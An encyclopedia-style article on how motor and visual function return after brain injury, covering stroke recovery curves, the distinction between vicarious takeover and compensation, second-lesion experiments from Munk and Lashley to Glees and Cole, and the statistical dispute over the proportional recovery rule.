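# Recovery of Function After Brain Injury: Remapping, Takeover by Other Areas, and What Recovery Shows About the Lost Circuit

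## Brain injury, recovery and the ways a function can return

Recovery of function after brain injury is the complete or partial return of an ability that the injury took away. A man who cannot close his right hand on the day after a stroke may be holding a cup with it two months later, although the dead tissue has not grown back. Physiologists have argued about the reason for roughly a century and a half. One old proposal is that another part of the brain takes over the dead part's work, but other explanations involve no takeover. The dispute also matters outside the clinic, because much of what is known about the function of a brain area comes from seeing which abilities are lost when that area is destroyed. If a lost ability returns without the area, it is no longer obvious what the original loss showed about the area's function.

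In most strokes, a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain, and cells there die from lack of oxygen, leaving an area of dead tissue called an infarct. The infarct forms fast. Nudo (2013), in *Recovery after brain injury*, describes experiments on mice in which neurons severely short of blood lost their dendritic spines, the small knobs on which they receive many of their inputs, in less than ten minutes. The spines returned if blood flow was restored within an hour. Some tissue near an infarct, called the penumbra, gets enough blood to survive but too little to work. *Where are aphasia theory and management "headed"?* lists the treatments that can still rescue it, such as dissolving or pulling out the clot. Researchers call tissue next to the damage perilesional. Ipsilesional areas are in the damaged hemisphere, and contralesional areas are in the undamaged one.

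### How the cortex moves a hand

Primary motor cortex, or M1, is the strip of cortex with the most direct control over movement, mainly of the opposite side of the body. The motor areas in front of it, together called premotor cortex, have their own hand representations and connections to the spinal cord. Fibres from all these areas run in the corticospinal tract, the bundle that carries commands for skilled movement. About half of the tract's fibres from the frontal lobe come from M1, according to Hoogewoud, Hamadjida and colleagues (2013), *Comparison of Functional Recovery of Manual Dexterity after Unilateral Spinal Cord Lesion*. The tract passes through the internal capsule, a narrow channel deep in the hemisphere, and down into the brainstem. *A narrative review of motor control dual pathways* reports that 75 to 90% of the fibres cross the midline there, which is why a stroke in the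 right hemisphere can weaken the left hand.

Almost all the corticospinal fibres for the hand cross to the other side. Lemon (2019), in *Recent advances in our understanding of the primate corticospinal system*, reports that when anatomists injected a tracer into the hand and arm region of M1 in macaques, 98% of the labelled endings were in the opposite half of the spinal cord. About 10% of fibres from the leg region ended on the same side. *Retrospective analysis of 11 patients with ipsilateral hemiplegia* examines rare cases of weakness on the same side of the body as the stroke. One possible cause is a tract that never crossed.

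Some corticospinal fibres end directly on motoneurons, the spinal cells that drive the muscles. Adult rodents lack this direct connection. Lemon links the connection to the ability to move one finger without the others, which fits the lesion evidence. Monkeys permanently lost independent finger movement when experimenters cut the whole tract in the brainstem, but often regained much of it when the cut was incomplete. A fairly small remnant of the tract can apparently support a good deal of hand function.

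Premotor cortex is less well placed because its spinal fibres end mainly in the upper neck, several segments above the motoneurons of the hand. In an uninjured monkey it influences the fingers largely through M1, as Hoogewoud and colleagues point out. Anyone who proposes that premotor cortex replaces M1 therefore has to explain how its commands reach the fingers. The site of the damage also matters. Harris-Love and Harrington (2017), in *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation to Enhance Upper Limb Motor Practice Poststroke*, note that corticospinal fibres lie so close together in the internal capsule that even a small infarct there can severely impair movement. Such an infarct can cut off premotor cortex along with M1, whereas an infarct confined to M1 spares the premotor fibres.

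### Weeks of improvement, then a plateau

Spontaneous recovery is improvement that occurs without specific training or treatment. In patients it is partly an inference, since nearly all of them get some therapy. *Benefits and Importance of Early Rehabilitation in Patients After Stroke* reports that improvement levels off within about ten weeks regardless of the type and intensity of therapy, which suggests that some of the improvement is spontaneous.

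The usual yardstick for the arm is the Fugl-Meyer score, a clinical scale of impairment from 0 to 66, where 66 is unimpaired. The examiner asks for a series of voluntary movements and looks, among other things, at whether the patient can escape the stereotyped couplings that often follow a stroke, in which lifting the shoulder, say, bends the elbow as well. Van der Vliet, Selles and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Upper Limb Motor Impairment Recovery after Stroke*, fitted curves to repeated Fugl-Meyer scores from 412 people after a first stroke caused by a blocked vessel. Their model has the form

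score at week *t* = *a* + *r* × (66 − *a*) × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

where *a* is the score just after the stroke, *r* is the share of the possible gain that the patient eventually makes, and *τ* is the time in weeks by which about 63% of that gain has arrived. The idea of measuring gain against the room left on the scale comes from the proportional recovery rule, whose statistics are in dispute. Five subgroups came out of the fit.

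| Share of patients | Eventual share of possible gain (*r*) | Time constant in weeks (*τ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.09 | 5.3 |
| 14% | 0.46 | 10.1 |
| 11% | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| 18% | 0.89 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 0.93 | 1.2 |

A patient who starts at 20 and follows the curve with *r* = 0.89 reaches about 46 within three weeks and finishes near 61. One who starts at 3 in the poorest subgroup finishes near 9, so an average over all 412 patients would describe neither of them.

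Other measures show roughly the same timing. In the studies that *Finding an optimal rehabilitation paradigm after stroke* collects, 80% of patients had reached their best arm function within three weeks and 95% within nine. Patients who cannot straighten their fingers at first will most likely regain that movement within eight weeks if they regain it at all (*When Does Return of Voluntary Finger Extension Occur Post-Stroke?* followed such patients from the first days). Arm function can keep changing for longer than these figures suggest. *Impairments of the ipsilesional upper-extremity in the first 6-months post-stroke* found that the weakened arm improved up to week 12 in the group as a whole, and that some individuals kept changing until week 26, a few of them for the worse. *Case Report* describes a man who regained separate finger movements five years after his stroke, an unusually late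 recovery.

Many people never regain useful hand function. *Robotic neurorehabilitation* gives estimates of 33 to 70% for those who do, a range that may reflect differences in who was studied and what counted as useful. By a stricter test, about 65% of patients still cannot use the affected hand in their usual activities at six months, according to *Functional MRI using robotic MRI compatible devices for monitoring rehabilitation*.

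### Four explanations for one bead

Suppose a woman cannot pick up a bead from a table in the first week after her stroke but can in the eighth.

The M1 neurons that move her fingers may have survived but been silenced by swelling, poor blood supply or diaschisis, a loss of activity in areas that no longer receive input from the infarcted tissue. If so, they resumed functioning once these effects subsided, and she had nothing to relearn.

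Alternatively, her corticospinal tract may have lost many fibres, and the endings of the survivors may have multiplied or grown stronger, so that she can again bring finger and thumb together on the bead. Nudo describes similar growth in rats, in which a marker of growing nerve fibres rose beside the infarct between days 3 and 14, and a marker of new synapses rose between days 14 and 60. Other pathways can also strengthen. Six months after the tract was cut on one side in macaques, a pathway from the brainstem excited some forearm and hand muscles considerably more strongly than in intact animals, and Lemon thinks this may help a crude grasp to return. Strengthening is called unmasking when the inputs or outputs existed before the injury but had little visible effect. It can begin within hours, according to *Elderly Stroke Rehabilitation*, which is too soon for new fibres to have grown any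 distance.

Vicarious takeover is a bolder claim, that a surviving area performs a function of the destroyed area which it did not perform before. The woman's premotor cortex would now send the finger commands that M1 used to send. Researchers use the term loosely. Harris-Love and Harrington define vicariation as an intact area taking on a function of the lesioned area, but they also apply it to areas that only increase their involvement. An area that did a fifth of the job before the injury and now does half has not acquired a new function, and counting such cases makes takeover much easier to find.

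The last possibility is compensation, in which she reaches the same goal by different movements or another strategy. For example, she may drag the bead to the table's edge and catch it in her palm, or use the other hand. Restitution, by contrast, means performing the act as she did before the injury, with the same movements.

Nothing stops several of these from happening in the same patient, and the mixture may well change from week to week.

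### What behaviour leaves open

If the examiner only counts beads, all four explanations predict the same result. Filming the hand helps to expose compensation. Hoogewoud and colleagues had macaques pick food pellets out of slots wide enough for only one finger, and classed the recovery as "true" only if the animal went back to its old movements. But revived neurons, strengthened fibres and a takeover by premotor cortex could each produce those movements. A grip that looks restored may also be controlled differently than before. Lemon cites monkeys whose precision grip, the pinch between thumb and index finger, returned to its former level after damage to the tract in the neck, though recordings still showed small differences in the pattern of muscle activity.

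Caronni, Amadei and colleagues (2026), in *How deep is your recovery?*, argue more generally that whether an improvement counts as recovery or compensation depends on the level at which it is described. Many combinations of joints and muscles can put the hand in the same place, so a patient who cannot straighten the elbow can still reach a glass by leaning the trunk forward. This is recovery at the level of the hand's path but compensation at the level of the joints. They extend the argument to neurons. When the infarct is stable and dead neurons do not regrow, any later improvement is compensation at this level, because other cells are making up for the lost ones. That seems right, but it means that "true recovery" has no fixed meaning until someone names the level. Restitution, as defined above, concerns movements and leaves open which neurons produce them.

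When a person or animal relearns something faster than they first learned it, psychologists call this savings and take it as a sign that part of the original learning was retained. Savings after a brain injury would be evidence that the survivor did not start from nothing, but would not show where the retained part was.

### Motor maps

Physiologists can map the cortex directly instead of relying only on behaviour. A motor map shows which movement each point evokes when an experimenter stimulates it with a weak current through a microelectrode. In the procedure Nudo describes, the experimenter lowers a fine glass electrode about 1.75 mm into the cortex of an anaesthetised monkey, to the layer that holds the corticospinal cells. The experimenter then delivers 13 brief pulses of at most 30 microamperes, notes whether a finger, the wrist or the shoulder moves, and repeats the test a quarter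 of a millimetre away. One squirrel monkey's hand map took 321 sites. The procedure does little harm, so experimenters can map the same animal before and after an injury.

Remapping is a measured change in such a chart, or in a chart of sensory responses, whatever its cause. A map can shift without injury: healthy monkeys that practised taking pellets from small wells for less than two weeks showed larger finger zones afterwards. It can also shift because the animal has begun to compensate. Nudo gives the example of rats with damage to their equivalent of M1, which got better at reaching for pellets. Five weeks on, however, the finger zones in their spared premotor area had shrunk and the zones for the upper limb had grown. He takes this to mean that the animals had found a different way to reach. A map on its own shows what a point of cortex can make the body do under stimulation, but not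 whether the animal relies on that point when it picks up a pellet.

### The second-lesion test

A second-lesion test checks whether a candidate area supports a recovered ability. After the animal has recovered, the experimenter damages or silences that area and looks to see whether the ability disappears. Removing a part is called ablation, a term researchers also use for setting some of the weights or activations in an artificial neural network to zero. In animals, temporary silencing is often preferable to permanent damage. Hoogewoud and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, at several points in one motor area, and had the monkey repeat the pellet task 30, 45 and 60 minutes later.

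Performance may drop for reasons other than the silencing of the injected area. The animal may be tired after a long session, so the experimenter also tests the hand on the same side as the lesion, which the silenced hemisphere hardly controls. The injection itself might do harm, but the same laboratory had earlier injected plain saline into intact monkeys and seen no effect. The drug might also seep into neighbouring cortex. The safeguard against this is distance, but the margin is small because the injections were mostly 2 to 3 mm from the old M1 hand area and the drug spreads an estimated 1 to 2 mm.

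None of these checks addresses the most serious alternative, which is that the area was needed all along. If silencing the ventral premotor cortex of a recovered monkey makes its grip fail, the area may have taken over a lost function, or it may only be doing what it always did. *Neuroplasticity and Recovery in M1 Lesion Monkeys* notes that silencing the front part of this area has a dramatic effect on the dexterity of uninjured macaques too. The same silencing therefore has to be tried in an uninjured animal. The injury has changed what the area contributes only if the healthy hand works well without the area and the recovered hand does not. Kermadi, Liu and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of reversible inactivation of the supplementary motor area (SMA)*, supply such a baseline for the SMA, since two monkeys reached and grasped with one hand as before while it was silenced. The baseline for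 dorsal premotor cortex is slightly less clear. Hoogewoud and colleagues cite work in intact monkeys that found no effect on dexterity, whereas *Neuroplasticity and Recovery in M1 Lesion Monkeys* describes less impact than in M1, which leaves room for some effect.

The test can also rule a candidate out. *Reduction of the hand representation in the ipsilateral primary motor cortex* reports that, in three monkeys with a cut on one side of the spinal cord in the neck, silencing M1 on the same side as the cut did not worsen the partly recovered hand on that side. The hand's recovered function therefore did not depend on that piece of cortex, at least in the short run.

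That qualification also applies to healthy animals and people. Harris-Love and Harrington describe an experiment in which magnetic pulses through the skull suppressed the left dorsal premotor cortex of healthy volunteers, yet their right hands performed as well as before. Brain imaging showed that the matching area on the right had become more active, and when the experimenters disrupted that area too, performance fell. So when silencing an area doesn't impair a healthy hand, the area may still have been contributing, with another area compensating immediately. If silencing an area has no effect before an injury and a clear effect after it, the area may seem to have taken over a lost function, but the same pattern could also arise because the injury removed the substitute.

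## Munk's dogs and Lashley's rats: the first tests of vicarious function

The idea that surviving cortex can take over the work of destroyed cortex came out of an older dispute about whether different parts of the cortex do different work. In 1824 the French physiologist Pierre Flourens argued for the unity of the brain. He granted that the parts of the nervous system have their own properties. But as Brown, Bligh and Garden recount in *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* (2021), he held that exciting any one point excites all the others, and that mental processes have no separate locations because they are aspects of a unitary spirit. On this view, recovery from a partial injury needs little explanation, since the remaining cortex keeps doing what it already did.

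Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig made that position much harder to defend in 1870. They applied weak currents to the exposed cortex of dogs and found points that moved particular muscles on the opposite side of the body. Other physiologists immediately attacked their technique. In 1924, the American psychologist Karl Lashley still described the function of this excitable cortex as a subject of almost continuous controversy in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*.

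Friedrich Goltz was the best-known opponent of localisation. He removed large parts of the cortex from dogs and stressed how much the animals could still do. In 1881 he debated David Ferrier, whose monkeys had lost the use of particular limbs after much smaller removals. Brown and colleagues write that the debate seemed to be decided in favour of localisation, though some doubters remained. But the abilities of Goltz's dogs were real, and anyone who believed in localised centres had to explain why animals that had lost a centre so often recovered its function.

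### Dogs that learned to see again

Hermann Munk, a physiologist in Berlin, held to localisation and offered such an explanation. In the late 1870s he operated on dogs, removing a small round piece of cortex from each occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. The dogs could evidently still see, because they walked about freely and avoided obstacles. But they gave no sign of recognising what they saw. They passed by food unless they smelled it, did not shrink from the whip, and no longer greeted people they knew. Munk called this condition *Seelenblindheit*, or mind-blindness. Over the following weeks the dogs learned again what things looked like, much as a puppy does, until their behaviour seemed normal. When Munk removed the whole visual region on both sides, the dogs stayed blind.

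Munk concluded that the excised spot had held the dog's visual memories. The cortex around it was intact, so the dog could still see, and new memories could form there. This is a claim of vicarious takeover as defined earlier, since the surrounding cortex had not stored those memories before. The claim is also narrow, because the substitute had to lie in the same visual region and the dog formed new memories rather than recovering the old ones.

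Munk's dogs recovered after a partial removal but not after a complete one, so the recovered vision depended on the surrounding cortex. This does not show that the surrounding cortex took over the lost function. A dog without that cortex sees nothing, so it would fail to recognise its food whether or not a takeover had occurred. The mind-blindness might also have lifted because swelling around the wound went down.

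### The search for a substitute area

Lashley applied the second-lesion test to rats in a 1922 paper on vicarious function after destruction of the visual areas. He trained rats to choose a lit alley over a dark one and then destroyed the occipital cortex. The rats lost the habit but relearned it about as easily as they had first learned it. Lashley then operated on them again, destroying other parts of the cortex that varied from rat to rat, but found no region whose loss abolished the relearned habit. Several regions might have shared the function, or structures below the cortex might have performed it.

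Lashley (1926), in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, retested the same habit in more rats. The lit alley led to food, and the dark one had a floor grill to punish errors. Each rat had ten trials a day until it made thirty correct choices in a row. Lashley destroyed parts of the occipital third of the cortex on both sides with a heated instrument and left the size and shape of the damage largely to chance.

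Lashley operated on 48 rats before they had learned anything. They lost between 3.5 and 43.9% of their cortex, yet they averaged 122 trials and 39 errors in learning the habit, against 128 trials and 42 errors for intact rats. Another 49 rats learned the habit first, lost between 1.5 and 31.9% of their cortex, and relearned it after a week's rest. They averaged 45 trials and 14 errors, so the group as a whole showed considerable savings, but individual rats varied widely. One that had lost 7.7% of its cortex made no errors at all, while another that had lost 29.1% made 40, more than the 29 it had made when it first learned.

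Lashley expressed the relation between damage and errors as a rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger lesion always goes with more errors and 0 if the two are unrelated. It was 0.72 for rats relearning the habit and 0.09 for rats learning it for the first time.

The occipital cortex thus seemed to matter for keeping the habit but not for acquiring it. Lashley proposed that a rat can form the habit with any sufficiently large piece of cortex, and that the memory normally ends up in the occipital region because the fibres carrying visual signals arrive there. He suggested that these fibres also keep the rest of the cortex from doing the same job, and that other parts take over once the occipital areas are gone, although he had looked for these parts and failed to identify them.

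He did rule out some mundane explanations. Diaschisis should fade with time, so he gave ten more rats two weeks of rest instead of one. They relearned no better than rats with similar lesions and a shorter rest. Blind patches in the visual field should have handicapped first-time learners as much as relearners, but the first-time learners showed no handicap.

That last argument assumes that both groups were learning the same thing. Lashley had not determined whether the rats were responding to the image of the lamp or to the general brightness of the box, and thought it was probably both. An intact rat could have learned to look for a bright spot in a certain place. Without its visual cortex, it might have had to learn the task again using only the total amount of light. *Visual Memory, Brightness and Flux*, an encyclopedia entry, reports a similar suggestion made by Bauer and Cooper in 1964.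 They proposed that the memory was not stored in the neocortex, and that the rat needed visual cortex only to see the stimulus as a pattern. The relearning would then be compensation by a cruder kind of vision, without takeover by another area.

Two further findings fit this reading, though neither is decisive. One untrained rat in Lashley's series had damage that reached the visual parts of the thalamus, which relay signals from the eye to the cortex. It needed 280 trials and made 132 errors, whereas no rat with damage to the cortex alone needed more than 200 trials. Braun, Meyer and Meyer (1966), in *Sparing of a brightness habit in rats following visual decortication*, found that low doses of amphetamine helped rats without visual cortex to re-establish a black-white discrimination. Part of the habit may have survived the operation in a form the rats could not easily use, but a stimulant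 might also speed up fresh learning.

Lashley used the same rats to test an idea he attributed to Munk and others, that the visual area has a focal point surrounded by less important cortex. If so, large lesions might do more harm only because they hit this point more often. He overlaid drawings of the lesions from the seven rats that had made thirty or more errors in relearning. The only area all seven had lost was a patch on the upper surface of the occipital region, but seven other rats had lost the same patch and made no more than two errors each. He then overlaid the lesions of the 21 rats that had made five errors or fewer, which together covered the entire occipital third except for its far edge on the right side.

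This rules out a single indispensable spot, but not a matching pair with one in each hemisphere. Many of the lesions were lopsided. One rat could have lost the critical spot on the left and managed with the one on the right, while another did the reverse. The combined drawing would then show both spots destroyed, though each rat still had one. Lashley's later work gives this possibility some support. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1933), Lashley and Wiley mentioned critical areas that Lashley had since found for pattern vision in the rat, and they expected lopsided lesions to give somewhat different results.

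### Equipotentiality and mass action

Lashley drew two principles from this work, and textbooks usually give them together. Equipotentiality concerns the location of the damage. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* gives his definition as, roughly, the ability of any intact part of an area to carry out the functions lost when other parts are destroyed. Mass action concerns the amount of damage, and holds that the ability declines as more tissue is destroyed. The two are easy to run together because Lashley did so himself. *The Influence of "Background Theories"* (Liggieri, 2026) quotes him as saying that the rate at which animals form some habits after brain injury is "directly proportional to the extent of injury" (mass action) "and independent of the position" (equipotentiality).

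Equipotentiality and mass action could each be true without the other. Suppose an area has ten parts, any one of which is enough for perfect performance. The parts are equipotential, but there is no mass action, because performance doesn't suffer until all ten are destroyed. If instead each part makes its own contribution, with one handling touch, another vision and another the sense of direction, larger lesions remove more contributions and cause more errors, although no part can stand in for another. A strong correlation between lesion size and errors therefore doesn't by itself support equipotentiality. Testing equipotentiality requires comparing lesions of the same size in different places.

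Neither principle implies vicarious takeover in the sense used here. If all parts of the rat's visual area shared in the brightness habit from the start, the parts that survive a small lesion are continuing what they already did. Lashley's proposal that cortex outside the visual area took over the habit was a separate and stronger claim.

### Mazes and errors

In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929) Lashley extended both principles from the visual area to the whole cortex. His rats learned mazes with one, three or eight blind alleys after lesions in all parts of the cortex, or relearned mazes they had mastered before the operation. Lashley and Wiley list the correlations between lesion size and performance, which they measured by errors wherever they could.

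| Blind alleys in the maze | First learning after the lesion | Relearning after the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.65 | not listed |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

Damage mattered more in harder mazes. The difficulty of the three mazes was in the ratio 1 to 2.2 to 6.5 for intact rats and 1 to 3.5 to 20.6 for injured rats. Learning also declined more steeply with damage than "directly proportional" suggests. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone reanalysed the results for one maze and found that the rate of learning varied with the sixth power of the amount of cortex remaining. If the rate is proportional to that power, a rat that keeps 80% of its cortex learns at about a quarter of the normal speed (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

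The evidence for equipotentiality was weaker. Lashley grouped the rats by the area he had damaged, compared their errors, and concluded that equal amounts of damage had about equal effects everywhere. The groups differed from equality by 13% on average. Four years later he and Wiley conceded that this difference might have been real. Lashley had compared few animals, and the damaged areas overlapped considerably, which would tend to even out the averages.

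They repeated the work with 127 injured rats and four mazes that differed only in the number of blind alleys, from 4 to 16. The lesions destroyed 1.3 to 65.3% of the cortex. The injured groups made 7 to 17 times as many errors as intact rats, and 51 of the injured animals had not mastered their maze after 150 trials. Even rats with less than 10% of the cortex destroyed made about 50% more errors than intact rats. Across all the mazes, the correlation between lesion size and errors averaged 0.72, excluding each rat's first trial. Mass action in mazes is therefore a solid finding, at least as a description of groups.

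Individual rats with similar amounts of damage, however, performed very differently. In the shortest maze, one rat that had lost 24.6% of its cortex made 367 errors after the first trial, while one that had lost 25.2% made 38, which is within the range of the intact animals. In the longest maze, two rats had each lost 29.4%, and one made 501 errors while the other made 7,163. Something besides the amount of damage made a very large difference, and the location of the damage is an obvious candidate.

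### Objections to the maze experiments

A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell or the feel of its own movements, and if it loses one sense it can use the others. A small lesion may damage one of these senses and a large lesion several, so errors would rise with lesion size even if each sensory area served only its own sense. A strict localiser can therefore accept all the correlations between lesion size and errors. Lashley eventually responded by removing a sense beforehand. In 1943 he reported that rats already blinded lost a maze habit after occipital lesions. This suggests that the occipital cortex contributes something to maze running besides vision, or that the operation damaged something else.

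Damage beneath the cortex is a serious possibility. In the 1926 series, the amount of damage to the hippocampus, which lies under the rear part of the rat's cortex, correlated closely with the size of the cortical lesion. Lashley judged from the anatomy of the hippocampus that it probably had nothing to do with the brightness habit. The same judgment would probably be wrong for mazes, because later research has made the hippocampus one of the structures most closely associated with navigation. Lashley and Wiley acknowledged that removing a large part of the cortex unavoidably damages the structures below it.

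Later evidence also suggests that the location of damage matters. *From Action to Cognition* (Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois, 2021) reports that Roger Thomas re-examined some of Lashley's data and concluded that damage to the parietal cortex, in the upper middle part of the hemisphere, impaired maze performance regardless of the volume of the damage. Thomas and Mary Boyd then compared lesions in two places. *Posterior association cortex lesions in rats* reports that parietal lesions impaired rats in mazes, while temporal lesions, lower down on the side of the hemisphere, impaired them when the experimenters repeatedly switched which choice was correct. These different deficits suggest that the two areas are not interchangeable.

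Frederik Buytendijk, a Dutch physiologist, doubted that maze scores measured what Lashley thought they did, and repeated the experiment. Gruevska (2022), in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology*, describes the replication and the letters the two men exchanged. Buytendijk operated on at least twenty rats and got largely similar results, but he watched the animals' behaviour as well as counting their errors. All the injured rats had lost fine coordination. They were less active in the maze and reacted to noise either much too strongly or hardly at all. Any of these changes could slow a rat down and cause errors without affecting its ability to learn. He also warned that the heated instrument could kill or disable cells beyond the visible wound, making the lesions larger than they looked under the microscope. In a brain as small as a rat's, he thought, this made it hopeless to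 argue for or against localisation.

Buytendijk objected above all to the word "intelligence". One of his intact rats needed more than forty attempts to learn a new route that most of the others learned within twenty-five, and then ran it sixty times in a row without a mistake. He saw no reason to call that rat less intelligent than the rest.

Lashley's reply did not address the point about intelligence. He defended the maze as reliable, citing correlations of 0.85 to 0.95 between the scores of injured rats in two different mazes, and argued that unknown disturbances could only blur a consistent relation, not create one. That is true of random disturbances, but hippocampal damage that grows with the cortical lesion would create such a relation. Both sides had a case on reliability. In the figures Lashley published with Wiley, two mazes ranked injured rats consistently, with errors correlating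 at 0.84 to 0.92, but ranked intact rats with little consistency, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.49.

### Lashley's own limits

Lashley only partly deserves his reputation for denying localisation. In 1926 he claimed equipotentiality only within the visual area and only for the habit of telling light from dark. Rats in his earlier experiments had kept that habit after he destroyed frontal, parietal or temporal cortex, so he regarded it as localised in the occipital region. But he reported in a footnote that two rats lost the habit after he removed nearly all of the cortex in front of the visual area, and then relearned it in the normal time.

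The exceptions were clear by 1933. Lashley and Wiley listed 22 correlations from earlier studies and noted two clusters, six below 0.10 and thirteen above 0.50. Learning to open a box by pressing two platforms did not depend on lesion size once they allowed for motor disorders. Pattern vision depended on a particular area in an all-or-nothing way. Lashley told Buytendijk that of fifty rats with the same injury, 49 lost their vision for detail and one kept it, and admitted that he could not explain the exception.

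Lashley also retreated from his claims about intelligence. In the 1933 paper he said that talk of general intelligence would be justified only if maze learning correlated highly with tests that everyone agrees measure it. He claimed only that the mazes tap some function common to learning different mazes. That same year, the primatologist Robert Yerkes urged him to confine a generalisation about animals to the rat. Lashley replied that he often caught himself making such generalisations and sometimes failed to catch the error, as Liggieri found in their correspondence.

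### Second lesions in apes and monkeys

Lashley called the rat work a preliminary survey, to be checked by repeating the experiments in higher animals. Two second-lesion experiments in primates became the standard references on recovery of movement, but their results conflict.

Albert Leyton and Charles Sherrington published theirs in 1917, as part of a long study mapping the motor cortex of chimpanzees, gorillas and orang-utans with electrical stimulation. They removed the arm area from one hemisphere of a chimpanzee. The opposite arm was severely weak at first, but over the following weeks the animal regained much of its use, including that of the hand. Leyton and Sherrington then tested whether another area of cortex had taken over. Stimulating the cortex around the old lesion did not produce the lost hand movements. Removing neighbouring cortex did not bring the weakness back, and neither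 did removing the arm area of the other hemisphere. They concluded that none of these areas had taken over.

Paul Glees and Jonathan Cole reached the opposite conclusion in 1950. They used macaques and made much smaller lesions, confined to the part of the motor cortex where stimulation moved the thumb. The monkeys lost skill with the hand and then recovered it. When Glees and Cole stimulated the cortex again, they could evoke thumb movements from the edges of the lesion. When they removed those edges, the deficit returned. They concluded that the neighbouring cortex had taken over control of the thumb.

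The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Leyton and Sherrington removed most of an arm area, leaving little nearby cortex with any previous connection to the hand, whereas Glees and Cole left plenty. The edges of a thumb area may well have contributed to thumb movements all along, and testing this would have required monkeys that had lost only the edges. A second operation on the edges also enlarges the first lesion, and a larger lesion in the hand area should do more harm whether or not the surrounding cortex had taken over.

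Their maps are also hard to interpret because current applied to the surface of the cortex spreads, so a thumb movement evoked from the edge of a lesion might have come from cells some distance away. Microelectrode maps, which reduce this spread, came later.

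## The proportional recovery rule and the dispute over its statistics

Glees and Cole could operate on a monkey a second time to find out which tissue its recovered thumb depended on. Researchers can't do that to stroke patients, so they have looked for clues in how much patients recover. The best-known pattern is the proportional recovery rule, which holds that most patients regain about 70% of the arm function they lost, whether they lost a little or a lot. A constant proportion would suggest that one biological process produces most of the recovery. But much of the evidence for the rule was a correlation that can be strong even if the rule is false, and since 2018 researchers have argued about how much of the rule still holds.

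### Seventy per cent of the deficit

Prabhakaran and colleagues described the pattern in 2008. They found that the strongest correlate of a patient's improvement on the Fugl-Meyer scale at three and six months was the size of the initial deficit, as Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, recount. For most patients the relation was roughly

gain = 0.7 × (66 − initial score)

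A patient who scores 26 soon after the stroke has a deficit of 40 points. The predicted gain is 28, which brings the final score to 54. Someone who starts at 56 has a deficit of only 10, gains 7 and finishes at 63. The worse-off patient gains four times as much but still ends up nine points behind. (Whether those points mean that the old movements have come back is a separate matter.)

Other groups soon reported similar figures. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, counted more than 500 patients across studies in several countries, and the proportion seemed not to depend on age, sex, type of stroke or amount of therapy. Veerbeek, Winters and colleagues (2018), in *Is the proportional recovery rule applicable to the lower limb*, tested the rule in the leg, assessing patients within 72 hours of the stroke and again at six months. Others reported proportional recovery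 of language, attention and memory, and there was also a report of it in rats.

This breadth made a shared process plausible. Rehabilitation differs a lot between hospitals, so if therapy caused most of the improvement, the proportion recovered should differ too.

### Patients who do not fit

The rule has always had exceptions. Some severely impaired patients recover far less than 70% of their deficit, and researchers call them non-fitters. A patient who starts at 6 should reach 48 by the formula, but a non-fitter might never get much past 10. Researchers cannot identify these patients from the initial score alone, because others who start just as low recover as predicted.

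Byblow, Stinear and colleagues (2015), in *Proportional recovery after stroke depends on corticomotor integrity*, proposed that the difference lies in the corticospinal tract. They followed 93 patients for 26 weeks after a first stroke and tested the tract with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse through the skull excites the motor cortex. If enough of the pathway to the spinal cord still works, electrodes on the skin record a response from a muscle in the weak arm. Patients who had this response regained about 70% of what they had lost, even when they started with severe impairment. Patients without it recovered poorly, and the size of their deficit did not predict how much they gained.

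Chong and colleagues report that whether the response was present identified fitters with 85% accuracy and non-fitters with 91%. A brain-scan measure of how much the tract's structure differs between the two hemispheres also correctly classified 80% of patients at two weeks.

Byblow and colleagues also found that the proportion did not depend on the dose of arm therapy. One group of their patients received an extra 30 minutes a day, five days a week for four weeks, according to a commentary by Krakauer and Marshall (2015). That comes to ten hours, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of much larger doses.

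In the same year, Winters and colleagues published what looked like the most impressive result. They set aside 65 of 211 patients as non-fitters, and in the remaining 146 the initial score accounted for 94% of the variation in recovery. Hope and colleagues call effects of this size unprecedented in the prediction of human behaviour and were suspicious of them.

### A correlation with part of itself

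Suppose someone rolls a die twice and calls the second roll minus the first the "improvement". After a 1 the improvement can't be negative, and after a 6 it can't be positive. Low first rolls therefore tend to precede large improvements, although the first roll has no influence on the second. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling: the first roll is correlated with the improvement because it is used to calculate it.

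The size of the effect follows from the definition of a correlation. Let *X* be a patient's initial score and *Y* the final score. Let *sX* and *sY* be their standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread, and let *r* be the correlation between *X* and *Y*. The gain is *Y* − *X*. Its covariance with *X* is the covariance of *Y* with *X* minus the variance of *X*, or *r·sX·sY* − *sX*². The variance of the gain is *sX*² + *sY*² − 2*r·sX·sY*. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of *X* and of the gain gives

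correlation of *X* with (*Y* − *X*) = (*r·sY* − *sX*) / √(*sX*² + *sY*² − 2*r·sX·sY*)

If the initial score is unrelated to the final score, *r* is 0 and the formula reduces to −*sX* / √(*sX*² + *sY*²). The result is −0.71 when the two spreads are equal, as with the die, and −0.89 when the final scores spread half as widely as the initial ones. The sign is negative because people with low initial scores gain the most.

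The square of −0.71 is about 0.5, so the initial score would "explain" half of the variation in recovery even if the final scores were random numbers. The epidemiologist Yu-Kang Tu pointed this out in one of the reviews published with *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, by Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues. The usual significance test checks whether a correlation differs from zero, which is the wrong value to test against here.

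In stroke data the spread usually shrinks, which makes the problem worse. As long as *sY* is smaller than *sX*, the correlation can never be weaker than −√(1 − (*sY*/*sX*)²), whatever *r* is. In one study that Hope and colleagues examined, this ratio was about 0.48, so the correlation had to be −0.88 or stronger. If the rule were exactly true, the ratio would be 0.3, because each extra point in the initial score would add only 0.3 of a point to the final score. When Hope and colleagues simulated data of this kind and randomly shuffled the final scores among the patients, the correlation between initial score and gain hardly changed.

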